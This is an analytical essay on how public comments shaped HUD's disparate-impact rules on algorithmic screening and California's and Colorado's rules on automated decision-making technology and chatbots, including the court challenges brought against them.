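HUD argued that models can extend credit to people whom lenders have neglected. It also pointed out that a landlord who buys a standard score may not know what goes into it. A successful suit against one landlord would also leave every other customer using the same score. HUD therefore thought the applicant should sue the company responsible for the model.

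HUD denied creating a special exemption and wrote that applicants could rebut the defences, for example by showing that an input was correlated with race. But in the proposed regulation, HUD called each one a "complete defense". Defendants could also raise them in a motion to dismiss, before the applicant had any right to see the landlord's documents.

### The objections

HUD asked specifically for comments on algorithmic models. It reported receiving 45,758 comments in all (HUD, 2020), from individuals, legal aid groups, state attorneys general, insurers, lenders, estate agents and others. Supporters expected the proposal to reduce frivolous claims and increase access to affordable housing.

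Consumer and civil-rights groups criticised the algorithm defences. Consumer Federation of America (2019) wrote that the proposal would shield models from challenge over discriminatory results. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that such a defence would end the lawsuit instead of being one factor for the court to weigh. Center for Responsible Lending (2019) called algorithms "black boxes" in which discrimination is extremely difficult to detect. AI Now Institute (2019), commenting with a New York University law centre and several scholars, worried that algorithms would deepen existing racial inequality. Upturn, a group that studies technology and civil rights, made a similar case in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact* (Rieke, Koepke and Janardan, 2019).

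Computer scientists and statisticians joined rights groups in a coalition comment. New America's Open Technology Institute signed it and, in a separate comment, warned that the new hurdles would make these cases practically impossible for plaintiffs.

The first defence had a technical flaw because it examined inputs one at a time, whereas a model combines them. Suppose a model has 25 yes-or-no inputs, and each is "yes" for 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another group of the same size. Guessing a person's group from one input would be right 60 per cent of the time, so no input is a close proxy. If the inputs are unrelated within each group, guessing from all 25 would be right about 85 per cent of the time. The landlord could truthfully list 25 inputs that were each harmless, even if the model combined them in a way that largely revealed each applicant's race.

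HUD had a fair point about the second defence, since the company that designs a score is better placed to fix it. But the company might well argue that it neither rents homes nor makes loans, which could leave the applicant with nobody to sue.

### The defence that replaced them

HUD dropped all three defences from the final rule, published on 24 September 2020, conceding that they would probably have been "unnecessarily broad in their effect". It also thought it premature to address algorithms more directly while the law on them was still developing. States such as California and Colorado have since taken up that task. HUD attributed the changes to public comments and its own further consideration, so the objections probably had some influence.

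The 2020 rule replaced them with what the litigants called the outcome-prediction defence. A defendant could win by showing that a practice was meant to predict some outcome, that the prediction served a valid interest, and that the predicted outcome did not itself have a disparate impact on the protected group compared with similar people outside it. The plaintiff could still prevail by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would achieve the same result at no materially greater cost. The new defence was narrower than the old ones in that defendants could not use it until after the pleading stage, but it covered any predictive practice, including a landlord's unwritten rule against applicants with an old eviction.

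HUD used a lender as an example. If a model is too strict with a group, the members who do get loans should be unusually safe and default less often than other borrowers. If they default at least as often, HUD reasoned, the model is not too strict.

That comparison can mislead because it uses averages. Suppose a model ignores rent payments and therefore overstates the risk of applicants from one group. In effect, it approves members of this group only if their chance of default is at most 4 per cent, but approves other people with up to a 10 per cent chance. If 900 of 1,000 other approved borrowers have a 2 per cent chance of default and 100 have a 10 per cent chance, about 2.8 per cent will default. If every approved member of the group has a 4 per cent chance, the group will default more often, even though the model held it to a stricter limit. The lender could present these figures as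 evidence that the model was fair. A court could avoid the mistake by comparing only borrowers who barely qualified.

The defence also required data on outcomes for members of each group. Mortgage lenders record applicants' race under another law, but most landlords do not, and the rule kept a statement that it did not require or encourage anyone to collect such data. Many landlords would therefore have struggled to use the defence.

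Nobody had commented on this test because it first appeared in the final rule. A final rule may differ from the proposal if it is a "logical outgrowth" of it, which roughly means that commenters could have anticipated the change. HUD could argue that it had asked about defences for models and had chosen a narrower one. Its opponents could answer that nothing in the proposal suggested a test that compares outcomes among accepted applicants. The opponents' argument seems stronger, since statisticians would have had much to say about the test if they had known of it.

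### *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. HUD*

Two non-profit groups, the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and Housing Works, sued four days after the rule was published. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2020), they asked the federal trial court in Massachusetts to vacate it. Theirs was one of three suits against the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts federal court stays effective date and enjoins enforcement* (2020).

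Judge Mark Mastroianni ruled on 25 October, in *Memorandum and Order Regarding Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020). The plaintiffs had argued that the rule was contrary to law, that it was arbitrary and capricious, and that HUD should have taken comments on the outcome-prediction defence. The judge addressed only the second argument. He found that HUD had given essentially two reasons in its explanation, both probably inadequate.

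HUD's first reason was that the changes brought its test into line with *Inclusive Communities*. The judge thought both sides had exaggerated. The rule made plaintiffs allege at the outset that a practice was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary", and he accepted that these words came from the Supreme Court. He also noted that the plaintiffs had ignored an appeals court decision that supported HUD on this point. But he knew of no judicial decision containing several other parts of the rule, including:

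- the outcome-prediction defence;
- the requirement that a plaintiff's alternative be equally effective and impose no materially greater costs or other burdens; and
- the merging of what a plaintiff must allege with what a plaintiff must later prove.

He wrote that these changes risked "effectively neutering" disparate-impact liability and seemed inadequately justified.

The other reason was clarity. The judge found that the undefined terms, altered burdens of proof and "perplexing defenses" achieved the opposite.

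The judge's reasoning on the outcome-prediction defence is the strongest part of the opinion. An agency can't justify a change by saying that the Supreme Court called for it when the Court never mentioned anything like it. HUD might have justified the defence as its own policy choice, but the judge did not find that it had adequately supported that reason. He was less thorough on the costs of alternatives. HUD's proposal had cited *Wards Cove* (1989), a Supreme Court employment case, for that requirement, and the opinion does not discuss it. HUD could have pressed this point at a fuller hearing.

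The judge's 14-page opinion cites none of the 45,758 comments in the docket, although they included detailed criticism of the algorithm defences. He relied instead on the text of the rule, HUD's published reasons and earlier court decisions, and he ruled 27 days after the plaintiffs filed their complaint. The comments had their clearest effect earlier, when HUD abandoned the three original defences. They could have mattered more at a final judgment, when a court would have examined HUD's replies to them.

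The judge suspended the whole rule, including parts he had not criticised, such as a paragraph on state insurance law. HUD had asked courts, in a clause of the rule, to preserve whatever they could. The judge quoted the clause when describing the rule but did not discuss it in his analysis.

The ruling is weak precedent. A trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and Mastroianni decided only that the plaintiffs had a "substantial likelihood" of winning, at what he called a "very preliminary stage". He could have reached a different view after seeing the full record. Other courts may adopt his reasoning if it persuades them, but it contains little about predictive models because he did not examine how the new defence would work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. HUD* lists an appeal, but no higher court ruled on whether HUD's reasons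 were adequate.

### The reversals since

The new administration changed direction in January 2021. HUD (2021) proposed a return to the 2013 test, and HUD (2023) restored it after receiving another 10,113 comments. HUD said the test had "broke[n] no new ground", because every federal appeals court to consider the question before 2013 had already accepted liability for discriminatory effects. The 2020 rule never took effect, so no court has applied the outcome-prediction defence to a real model.

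In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leave the subject to the courts. It relied on an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability, and argued that case law had moved beyond the 2013 test and that courts owe no deference to its reading of the Act after *Loper Bright*.

HUD normally allows at least 60 days for comments but allowed 30 on the repeal. One of its reasons was that it had already reviewed 96 comments on the 2011 proposal, 45,758 on the 2019 one and 10,113 on the 2021 one. The FCC similarly used its 22 million comments to keep consumer complaints out of the net neutrality record. Most of HUD's earlier rulemaking concerned which test it should use, and all of it came before *Loper Bright*. HUD's other reason was that the repeal is only a "general statement of policy" that changes nobody's rights,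 which is hard to reconcile with removing a regulation that sets out who has to prove what.

The National Fair Housing Alliance counted 1,426 comments in the docket (Davis Vanguard, *HUD Faces Backlash over Plan to Repeal Key Anti-Discrimination Regulation*, 2026), about 3 per cent of the 2019 total. The Alliance (2026) then sorted the comments with several models and found with each one that most opposed the repeal. It urged HUD to give the majority more weight, which HUD has no legal duty to do.

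Other comments give HUD more to answer. NAR (2026), the estate agents' association, argued, perhaps unexpectedly, that disparate-impact liability is settled law and protects property rights against discriminatory local policies. Senators cited its comment in an April letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. NCSHA (2026), which represents state housing finance agencies, asked HUD to clarify the 2013 test, for example by spelling out what a plaintiff must show at the first step. By contrast, the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Backs HUD's Rescinding Disparate Impact Liability Rule* (2026) objects that the test punishes people who never intended to discriminate.

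NCSHA's request matters most for a future lawsuit. If the problem with the 2013 test is that it is out of date, the obvious remedy is to update it, which the January proposal does not consider. A final rule with the same gap would invite comparison with the repeal that never mentioned airbags. HUD should also explain what its own administrative law judges, who hear some fair-housing cases, should apply once the written test is gone.

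In August 2026 HUD (2026) extended the plan to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HUD is on firmer legal ground there, because the Supreme Court has read Title VI to prohibit only intentional discrimination. The notice reopened the January docket only for comments on the Title VI changes. Williams (2026) gives the deadline as 9 October. HUD had published no final version of either proposal by early December. Until it does, there is no final action to challenge in court, and landlords' screening models remain subject to the 2013 test.

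## California's rules on automated decisions

HUD dropped its algorithm defences in 2020 partly because the law on algorithms was still developing. That November, California voters approved Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to issue regulations on people's rights to get information about, and opt out of, a business's use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The measure did not define ADMT, and the definition became the most disputed point in the rulemaking.

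Under the final rules, a company that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, must tell them beforehand, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how the software produced its result. These duties start on 1 January 2027. The rules also cover risk assessments and annual cybersecurity audits.

### What California asks of an agency

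California's Administrative Procedure Act requires more than section 553. An agency must publish its proposal with an initial statement of reasons that explains why each provision is necessary. For a major rule, meaning one with an expected economic effect above $50 million in a year, it must also publish a standardised assessment of costs, benefits and jobs.

The first comment period lasts at least 45 days. Each time the agency then makes a substantial change, it must publish the new text and take comments for at least 15 more days. Federal agencies have more freedom to change a rule without taking further comments. HUD put its outcome-prediction defence into a final rule without taking comments on it, which a California agency could not lawfully have done.

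The agency answers objections in a final statement of reasons, where it explains how it changed the text or why it did not. It may answer similar points together.

Finally, the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body, reviews the rulemaking file, California's name for the administrative record. Its lawyers apply six standards:

- **Necessity:** the file contains substantial evidence that the provision is needed.
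- **Authority:** a statute allows the agency to adopt it.
- **Clarity:** the people it affects can easily understand it.
- **Consistency:** it does not conflict with existing law.
- **Reference:** the agency has identified the statute it is carrying out.
- **Non-duplication:** it does not merely repeat another law, unless the repetition makes the rule clearer.

The office also checks that the agency followed the procedure. A reviewer like this would probably have sent back the FCC's net neutrality repeal because the FCC left comments on Lifeline unanswered. But the office may not reject a rule because it dislikes the policy. Its approval also doesn't protect the agency in court, because state law forbids judges from considering the approval.

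### Four years of comments

The California Privacy Protection Agency first asked for views in 2021 and received 900 pages in response, according to *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. It asked again in February and March 2023 and held three public sessions in May 2024, all before the formal procedure began, according to the timeline in the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*.

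The agency published its formal proposal on 22 November 2024. It extended the comment period to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires, held two hearings, and later posted the written comments in at least nine parts. On 9 May 2025 it published a much narrower text. The National Law Review reports that the final comment period ran for 24 days and brought in more than 575 pages from 70 commenters.

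The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* contains 141 pages of responses to that round alone. The comment numbers run to at least 581, so staff seem to have split the 70 submissions into separate points. This makes them less likely to overlook one good sentence in a long letter, the mistake that got the EPA into trouble over the Good Neighbor Plan.

The board voted 5–0 to adopt the rules on 24 July 2025. The Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, and the agency announced the approval the next day.

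### From "facilitate" to "replace"

An early 2023 draft covered any system that facilitated human decisions even "in part". The November 2024 proposal covered technology that uses personal information to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Software substantially facilitated a decision if a person treated its output as a key factor. The final definition covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means the business uses the output without human involvement.

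Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications and has software score them all. A recruiter reads the 40 with the highest scores and hires five of those applicants. Under the proposal, the software was ADMT for all 2,000 applicants. Under the final text, it is still ADMT for the 1,960 whose applications nobody read. It is not ADMT for the other 40 if the recruiter knows how to interpret the scores, reviews them along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently.

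Businesses and their advisers had asked for something like this. One commenter in the file published by the California Privacy Protection Agency argued that "automated decisionmaking" was a term of art from European privacy law, and that the agency was trying to regulate decisions made by humans. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, made a more modest request in *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*, asking the agency to clarify "substantially facilitate" and focus on the riskiest uses.

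In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency explained that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use "at this time" and simplify compliance. It credited comments asking it to match other jurisdictions more closely. The match is imperfect, since the law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* places the final definition closer to European law and finds it narrower than Colorado's existing privacy act.

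In the last round, both sides objected to the new definition. One business commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems, and the agency replied that Proposition 24 contains no such limit. Other commenters warned that people tend to defer to software, and that companies had escaped New York City's law on hiring algorithms by keeping a human nominally involved. They proposed requiring reviewers to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency declined to add those words, but said that analysing the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources".

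If a company's reviewers approve a score every few seconds, a consumer or the agency itself can cite that answer to argue that no human was really involved. The agency also helped companies by confirming that a reviewer need not examine "all" the information about a person.

TechEquity, a non-profit, cited the insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and denied more than 300,000. Reviews that short would very likely fail the new test. The larger obstacle for those patients is that the agency also removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from its list of significant decisions, so the rules may not cover a refusal to pay a claim, however the insurer reaches that decision.

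The change from "facilitate" to "replace" was already in the text of 9 May, although Consumer Watchdog dates it to after the last comment round. The agency did change one phrase after that round closed. In the May text, ADMT "includes profiling", and commenters wanted the agency to add that the profiling must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The agency disagreed that the text was confusing but added nearly those words. It classed the addition as non-substantial, so it took no further comments.

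### Artificial intelligence

The November proposal defined "artificial intelligence" and used the term mainly in provisions on training. A business that used personal information to train ADMT or AI would have had to assess the risks if the system could be used for certain purposes, such as making significant decisions, generating deepfakes or operating generative models. People would also have had a right to opt out of some training uses.

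The final text no longer mentions AI. Businesses must still assess the risks of some kinds of training, such as training a facial-recognition system, but only if they intend to use the result for a listed purpose. Previously, it was enough that the system could be used that way. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, reports that the board had instructed staff to make both changes.

The agency said it deleted the definition of AI because the rules no longer used the term, but that does not explain why they stopped using it. It wrote that removing the training provisions would simplify implementation because the rules would cover less processing. It attributed the intent standard to public comments but did not say that any comment had led it to drop AI from the rules.

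Members of the California Legislature objected specifically to the proposed "ADMT/AI related regulations" in a joint letter filed on 19 February, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). They reminded the agency that they had debated many AI bills in 2024.

One commenter in the last round worried that companies would now call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency's reply is convincing, because the definition of ADMT covers any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making. A lender that rejects applicants with a language model has the same duties as one that uses a formula. The duties on developers are weaker, however, because a company that trains a model on personal information without one of the listed purposes in mind no longer has to assess the risks under this provision.

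### Behavioural advertising

The proposal treated profiling people for behavioural advertising as "extensive profiling", which would have required a risk assessment and given people a right to opt out. This included advertising based on a person's activity on the company's own site, such as a shop choosing advertisements based on a customer's past purchases. Californians already had a separate right to stop companies selling or sharing their data for advertising elsewhere, and they keep it.

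Finance companies were among the opponents. In AFSA's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025), two trade associations expressed "strong concerns" about several parts of the proposal, including this one. In May the agency removed the provision and added that a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer". It wrote that the change would reduce the number of risk assessments and that commenters had asked it to delete the term "extensive profiling". Consumer Reports (2025) called the "rollback of key protections" disappointing and asked the agency to restore the opt-out, but the agency did not.

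The agency's figures only weakly support its reason. It estimated that removing behavioural advertising cut the number of firms that must do risk assessments by 2 per cent. It put the remaining cost of those assessments at $621 million over ten years, which implies a saving of roughly $13 million. Firms would also save the cost of handling opt-outs, but the agency did not give a separate figure for it.

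### The governor's letter

Besides public comments, the agency faced pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom, who wrote to its board on 23 April 2025, two months after the first formal comment period closed. He warned that the proposal "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs" and said the agency could do its job "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". According to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, a lawyer for the ACLU of Northern California heard "industry talking points" in the letter.

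Staff had a weaker draft ready for the board's meeting on 1 May. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, blamed pressure from the technology industry, lawmakers and the governor. The agency did not mention the letter in its stated reasons for the three changes.

The file does not show how much difference the governor's letter made. He wrote that his office had been telling staff the same thing for a year, and the board was already discussing the comments in early April. At that meeting Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had sponsored Proposition 24, worried that companies would file more lawsuits than the agency's small staff could handle. Consumer Watchdog says the agency had also lost its first director and its most privacy-focused board member. Because the governor and the business commenters asked for much the same thing, the agency could follow his advice and truthfully cite the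 comments as its reason.

The outcome resembles the findings of the federal studies, in which business comments influenced final rules more than other comments did. Consumer groups won some smaller points. For instance, a company must now explain how it will make decisions about people who opt out, as commenters had suggested.

### What the changes saved

The agency estimated that its November proposal would cost businesses $9.725 billion over ten years, and that the final rules would cost $4.835 billion. Only part of the difference comes from the three changes above. The final estimate breaks down as follows:

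| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.438 billion | 71% |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | 13% |
| ADMT | $448 million | 9% |
| Updates to existing rules | $328 million | 7% |

Some of the reduction came from correcting the estimate and saved no one any money. The agency had assumed that businesses with an established security framework would need 30 per cent fewer hours for an audit. It then applied that discount to every business, reasoning that existing law already requires them all to have reasonable security.

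The agency expects 5,233 firms, 10 per cent of the businesses it regulates, to have duties under its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The cost works out to about $86,000 per firm over ten years. The agency based the 10 per cent on its "knowledge and expertise" and cited no survey.

The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, although the agency had made the audits lighter and postponed many of them. It explained that reductions in cybercrime would keep accumulating once the audits were fully in place, but that was equally true of the original version. The agency attributed all the benefits it could measure to the audits and risk assessments, so it estimated a cost for the ADMT rules but no benefit. It listed transparency and control over personal information among the benefits it could not quantify.

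### "Hollowed out" or harmful to the economy

Neither side was satisfied. In February, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had argued that the proposal exceeded the agency's authority, conflicted with the statute, encroached on work by the governor and legislature, and rested on a flawed economic assessment. After the vote, CalChamber (2025) said that the rules were "primed to cause significant harm to the state's already-struggling economy" and that the board had seemingly ignored the comments, the governor and some two dozen legislators. The claim that the board ignored these critics is hard to reconcile with the May text, which gave them much of what they wanted.

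TechNet, an industry group, said that a privacy agency should not be "broadly attempting to regulate the use of automated technology and AI", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. EPIC's litigation director told the board that the risk-assessment rules had been "hollowed out in troubling ways". Consumer Watchdog called the package "gutted", though it conceded that Californians would still have more protection than people in most states.

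### What a challenger could argue

Any interested person can ask a California court to declare a regulation invalid. The court can strike the rule down if the agency lacked authority, substantially failed to follow the required procedure, or had no substantial evidence in the rulemaking file that the rule was reasonably necessary.

A business that repeated the argument that "automated" means fully automated would have a weaker case against the final text, because it covers only decisions made without human involvement and the statute expressly includes profiling. The economic assessment is easier to challenge. In *Western States Petroleum Association v. Board of Equalization* (2013), the California Supreme Court invalidated a tax rule for oil refineries because the board had not properly assessed the rule's economic effect. A challenger could point to the unexplained 10 per cent and to estimated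 benefits that rose as the audits shrank. The agency could answer that it published its assumptions, revised them after comments and explained most of the revisions, which is considerably more than the EPA did for its eleven-car test.

Consumer groups would start from the statute, in which voters told the agency to write rules on the use of ADMT "including profiling". The agency has now excluded most profiling that does not lead to a significant decision. The groups could quote the agency's own answer that the law is not limited to "solely" automated decisions. They could also point out that the agency repeatedly gives "to simplify implementation" as a reason for removing protections, and that dropping behavioural advertising appears to save very little on risk assessments. The agency would reply that it is allowed to regulate in steps and that it left open revisiting the definitions.

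The agency would probably win that argument. The necessity standard applies to the provisions an agency adopts, so the agency does not have to prove that a provision it deleted was unnecessary. Consumer groups could instead seek a writ of mandate, arguing that the agency has not finished the job voters gave it, but a court would be unlikely to dictate the missing rules. A narrower claim is that the late phrase about profiling materially changed who is covered, which would mean the agency owed the public another 15 days of comment. But the definition already required the technology to replace human decision-making, so the phrase probably only made that explicit.

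The Chamber has sued the agency before, over the timing of earlier privacy rules. In June 2023 a Sacramento judge barred the agency from enforcing any new regulation for a year after it took effect (CalChamber, 2024). An appeals court sided with the agency in February 2024 (Duarte, 2024, *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County*), and the Chamber asked the state's Supreme Court to review the decision. The dispute was about what Proposition 24 required, so the comments in the file had little bearing on it.

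Nobody appears to have challenged the 2025 rules in court as of early December 2026. Businesses may see little reason to sue because the text is much closer to what they asked for. If consumer groups won a lawsuit, they could lose the remaining protections while the agency started again. Lawsuits may become more likely after the ADMT duties begin in January 2027, since a company the agency accuses of breaking the rules would have a much stronger reason to contest them.

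## Colorado's 2026 rulemaking on automated decisions and chatbots

Colorado adopted its own rules on automated decisions on 19 November 2026. It is too early for a lawsuit over them, but several comment letters seem written to prepare for one.

Colorado's 2024 act against discrimination by high-risk AI systems never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (ADMT Act), which replaced the earlier provisions with narrower duties. A company that uses ADMT in a "consequential decision" about someone, such as one on a job, loan, home or insurance, must give notice. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain it within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer "meaningful human review" as far as that is commercially reasonable. Developers must give their customers documentation on each tool's uses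 and limits. The Act covers non-profits and has no exemption for small organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

A companion act, HB 26-1263, requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, tell people that they are talking to a machine, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, adopt a protocol for suicide risk, and report to the attorney general every year. Both acts take effect on 1 January 2027.

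The legislature ordered the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to write rules on the explanations and on consumers' rights by that date. It merely allowed him to write others, including on chatbots. His Department of Law wrote one set of rules for both acts, on a tight schedule:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 June to 13 July | Informal comments, before any draft existed |
| 11 August | Department files draft rules and opens formal comments |
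| 4 September | Last day for comments to influence a revised draft |
| 6 October | Interim draft, which the Department had promised by 23 September |
| 26 October | Public hearing; written comments close that night |
| 19 November | Attorney general adopts the rules |

The public had 20 days to comment on the late interim draft. Technology, banking and other business groups complained at the hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

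Comments submitted in July had a weaker legal status than later ones. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the page that invited the July comments, said only that they "may be added" to the official record. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) said that all formal comments would be added. Commenters who wanted a judge to see an argument they had made in July therefore had good reason to file it again. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote in July, September and October, and its October letter incorporates the September one by reference.

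### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

The ADMT Act applies only if a tool's output materially influences the decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. California's rules, by contrast, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

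Business groups criticized this threshold before the Department drafted its rules. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, called it significantly lower than California's and asked the Department to tighten it and add clear presumptions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also asked for a definition. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) wanted the scope to match Colorado's existing privacy act. EPIC (2026), writing with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, instead asked for rules that would close some of the "loopholes in the legislative text".

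The August draft left the phrase undefined, and the notice asked the public to choose between two tests:

- Under what the Department called Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Other factors may matter more without making it so.
- Under Standard 2, an output is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor. It may qualify if other information played a significantly larger role.

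Suppose an employer gives interviews 90 per cent of the weight and a software score 10 per cent. One finalist gets 80 in the interview and 95 from the software, and the other gets 82 and 60. The totals are 81.5 and 79.8, so the first finalist gets the job, though the second would have won on the interview alone. Standard 1 would cover this decision because the software score changed the outcome. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role and that the Act therefore doesn't apply.

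Under both versions, the Department would presume that the output influenced the decision if it ranked, scored or classified the person, was consistent with the outcome, and either was seen by the decision-maker or screened what the decision-maker saw. The company could try to rebut this presumption. Under Standard 1, it might show that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it had to show that someone with the authority and understanding to decide had independently reviewed substantial other information.

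The interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, which the Chamber welcomed in Jordan Crenshaw's letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). The draft also let companies rebut the presumption with a consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum exam grade. In August, that option had appeared only under Standard 1. Both changes moved towards what the Chamber and CCIA wanted, but they don't prove that any one letter persuaded the Department, which had proposed both tests itself.

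The Chamber still objected to the phrase "consistent with the outcome", arguing that it confuses correlation with causation. It is right about the statistics, because if a reviewer and a tool each independently reject nine applicants in ten, the tool will agree with nine in ten of the reviewer's rejections by chance. The Chamber asked the Department to strike the phrase and make independent human review the governing test.

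The Department seems to have granted half of this request, in a way that leaves the Chamber worse off. Staney (2026), in the recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted rule as presuming influence when an output ranks or scores a person and the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The passages he quotes don't require the output to match the outcome. Instead, they list a decision that went against the software as evidence a company can offer in rebuttal. If the full rule has no such requirement, the presumption now covers more decisions than it did in October, because a company whose manager overrules the score has to prove it.

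In a hiring example in the adopted rules, a manager interviews every candidate, looks at their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. California's rules probably wouldn't cover the first manager's decisions, but in Colorado that manager needs records of the review to rebut the presumption.

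The company must also show that the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for the review. California's agency had declined to add similar words. They are also missing from the August versions of both tests and from the Chamber's list of the October factors. The addition helps consumers, so it was more probably a response to advocates than to business.

### What counts as meaningful human review

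Rule 7.7 of the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* detailed the right to a human review after a decision goes against someone. Where feasible, the reviewer could be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The reviewer needed training and enough knowledge of the subject, and could not use automated decision-making technology to assist the review. The company had to protect the reviewer from pressure and retaliation, acknowledge a request within 10 days, answer it within 45, and keep a written justification.

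The draft also distinguished reviews by what had gone wrong. In one example, a landlord declines to renew a lease because software predicts that the tenant is unlikely to pay. The tenant discovers that the software counted alleged breaches that an investigation had cleared her of. Running the software again would not help because it would still lack the investigation's findings, so a person has to read her evidence. In another, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the review ends once the reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum.

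The Act requires review only where it is "commercially reasonable", so cost limits the right. The draft listed seven considerations, including the harm to the person, the company's size and the extra cost, and required the company to prove that a review would be unreasonable. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable unless the company could show that the review was impossible or could not change the result.

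The October draft moved this provision to Rule 8.7. Crenshaw wrote that it "remains more prescriptive" than the Act, which in the Chamber's account requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override the decision. That account omits the reviewer's duty to consider "relevant, available primary evidence", for which the August draft cites the same statutory definition. The Chamber has a better argument about the ban on help from ADMT, since "human review" could ordinarily include a person using a tool. But the Act's definition of ADMT excludes software that merely summarises or organises material for a human reader, so a reviewer could still use a program to find the right documents.

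According to Staney, the adopted text kept at least these main features: the 10-day and 45-day limits and the ban on ADMT assistance. The Chamber's objections here therefore had much less effect than its objections on material influence.

Businesses did gain on a related right, the correction of personal data. The August draft let people ask a company to correct any materially inaccurate personal data behind a decision. The October draft made clear that they could not demand corrections to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The Chamber thanked the Department for this, and FPF had asked in July for simpler consumer rights. But Zweifel-Keegan describes the same limit as part of the Act, so the Department may have been correcting an omission.

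Two days before the hearing, Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, filed a comment that asked for records of what reviewers actually considered, as Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes. The August draft required a record of the evidence "available to the reviewer", which would be complete even if the reviewer had opened none of it. The comment raises a specific problem that the Department could fix by changing a few words. In the federal system, it would arguably be a significant comment.

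### How a Colorado court would review the rules

Under Colorado's own Administrative Procedure Act, anyone adversely affected by a rule can ask a state district court to review it, but only within 35 days after it takes effect, compared with six years under the federal default. If the rules take effect on 1 January 2027, the deadline is 5 February.

A court can set a rule aside if it is arbitrary or capricious, goes beyond the agency's authority, lacks substantial evidence in the record as a whole, or breaks the required procedure. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Nieto v. Clark's Market* (2021), three years before *Loper Bright*, the Colorado Supreme Court refused to require judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute when a better one is available.

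An agency must consider every submission and base the rule on the record, which must demonstrate a need for it. Unlike California's act, Colorado's does not expressly require an answer to each objection. How much evidence the agency needs depends on the kind of rule. In *Citizens for Free Enterprise v. Department of Revenue* (1982), the Colorado Supreme Court required substantial evidence where the need for a rule turns on a provable fact, and was more lenient where it rests mainly on policy. Most of the ADMT rules seem to rest mainly on policy. For example, measurement can't determine how much independence a reviewer should have.

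The chatbot rules are more vulnerable to legal challenge. When a rule involves scientific or technological issues, Colorado law requires the agency's statement of basis and purpose to evaluate the scientific or technological rationale. The August draft defined acceptable ways of measuring suicidal thoughts and named several clinical questionnaires, including the Columbia scale. Clinicians ask patients these questions directly, and whether the method works on a chat log is a scientific question. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), which accompanied the draft, explained the purpose of the chatbot rules but discussed no studies. If the final statement has the same gap, an operator could challenge the omission without having to prove that the rule is unwise.

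A challenger also has to show that the rules affect it. In its July letter, "Comments for the Record", NetChoice (2026), a trade association that has sued several states over internet laws, states that its members will be developers and deployers under one act and operators under the other. An association suing on its members' behalf would have to establish much the same thing.

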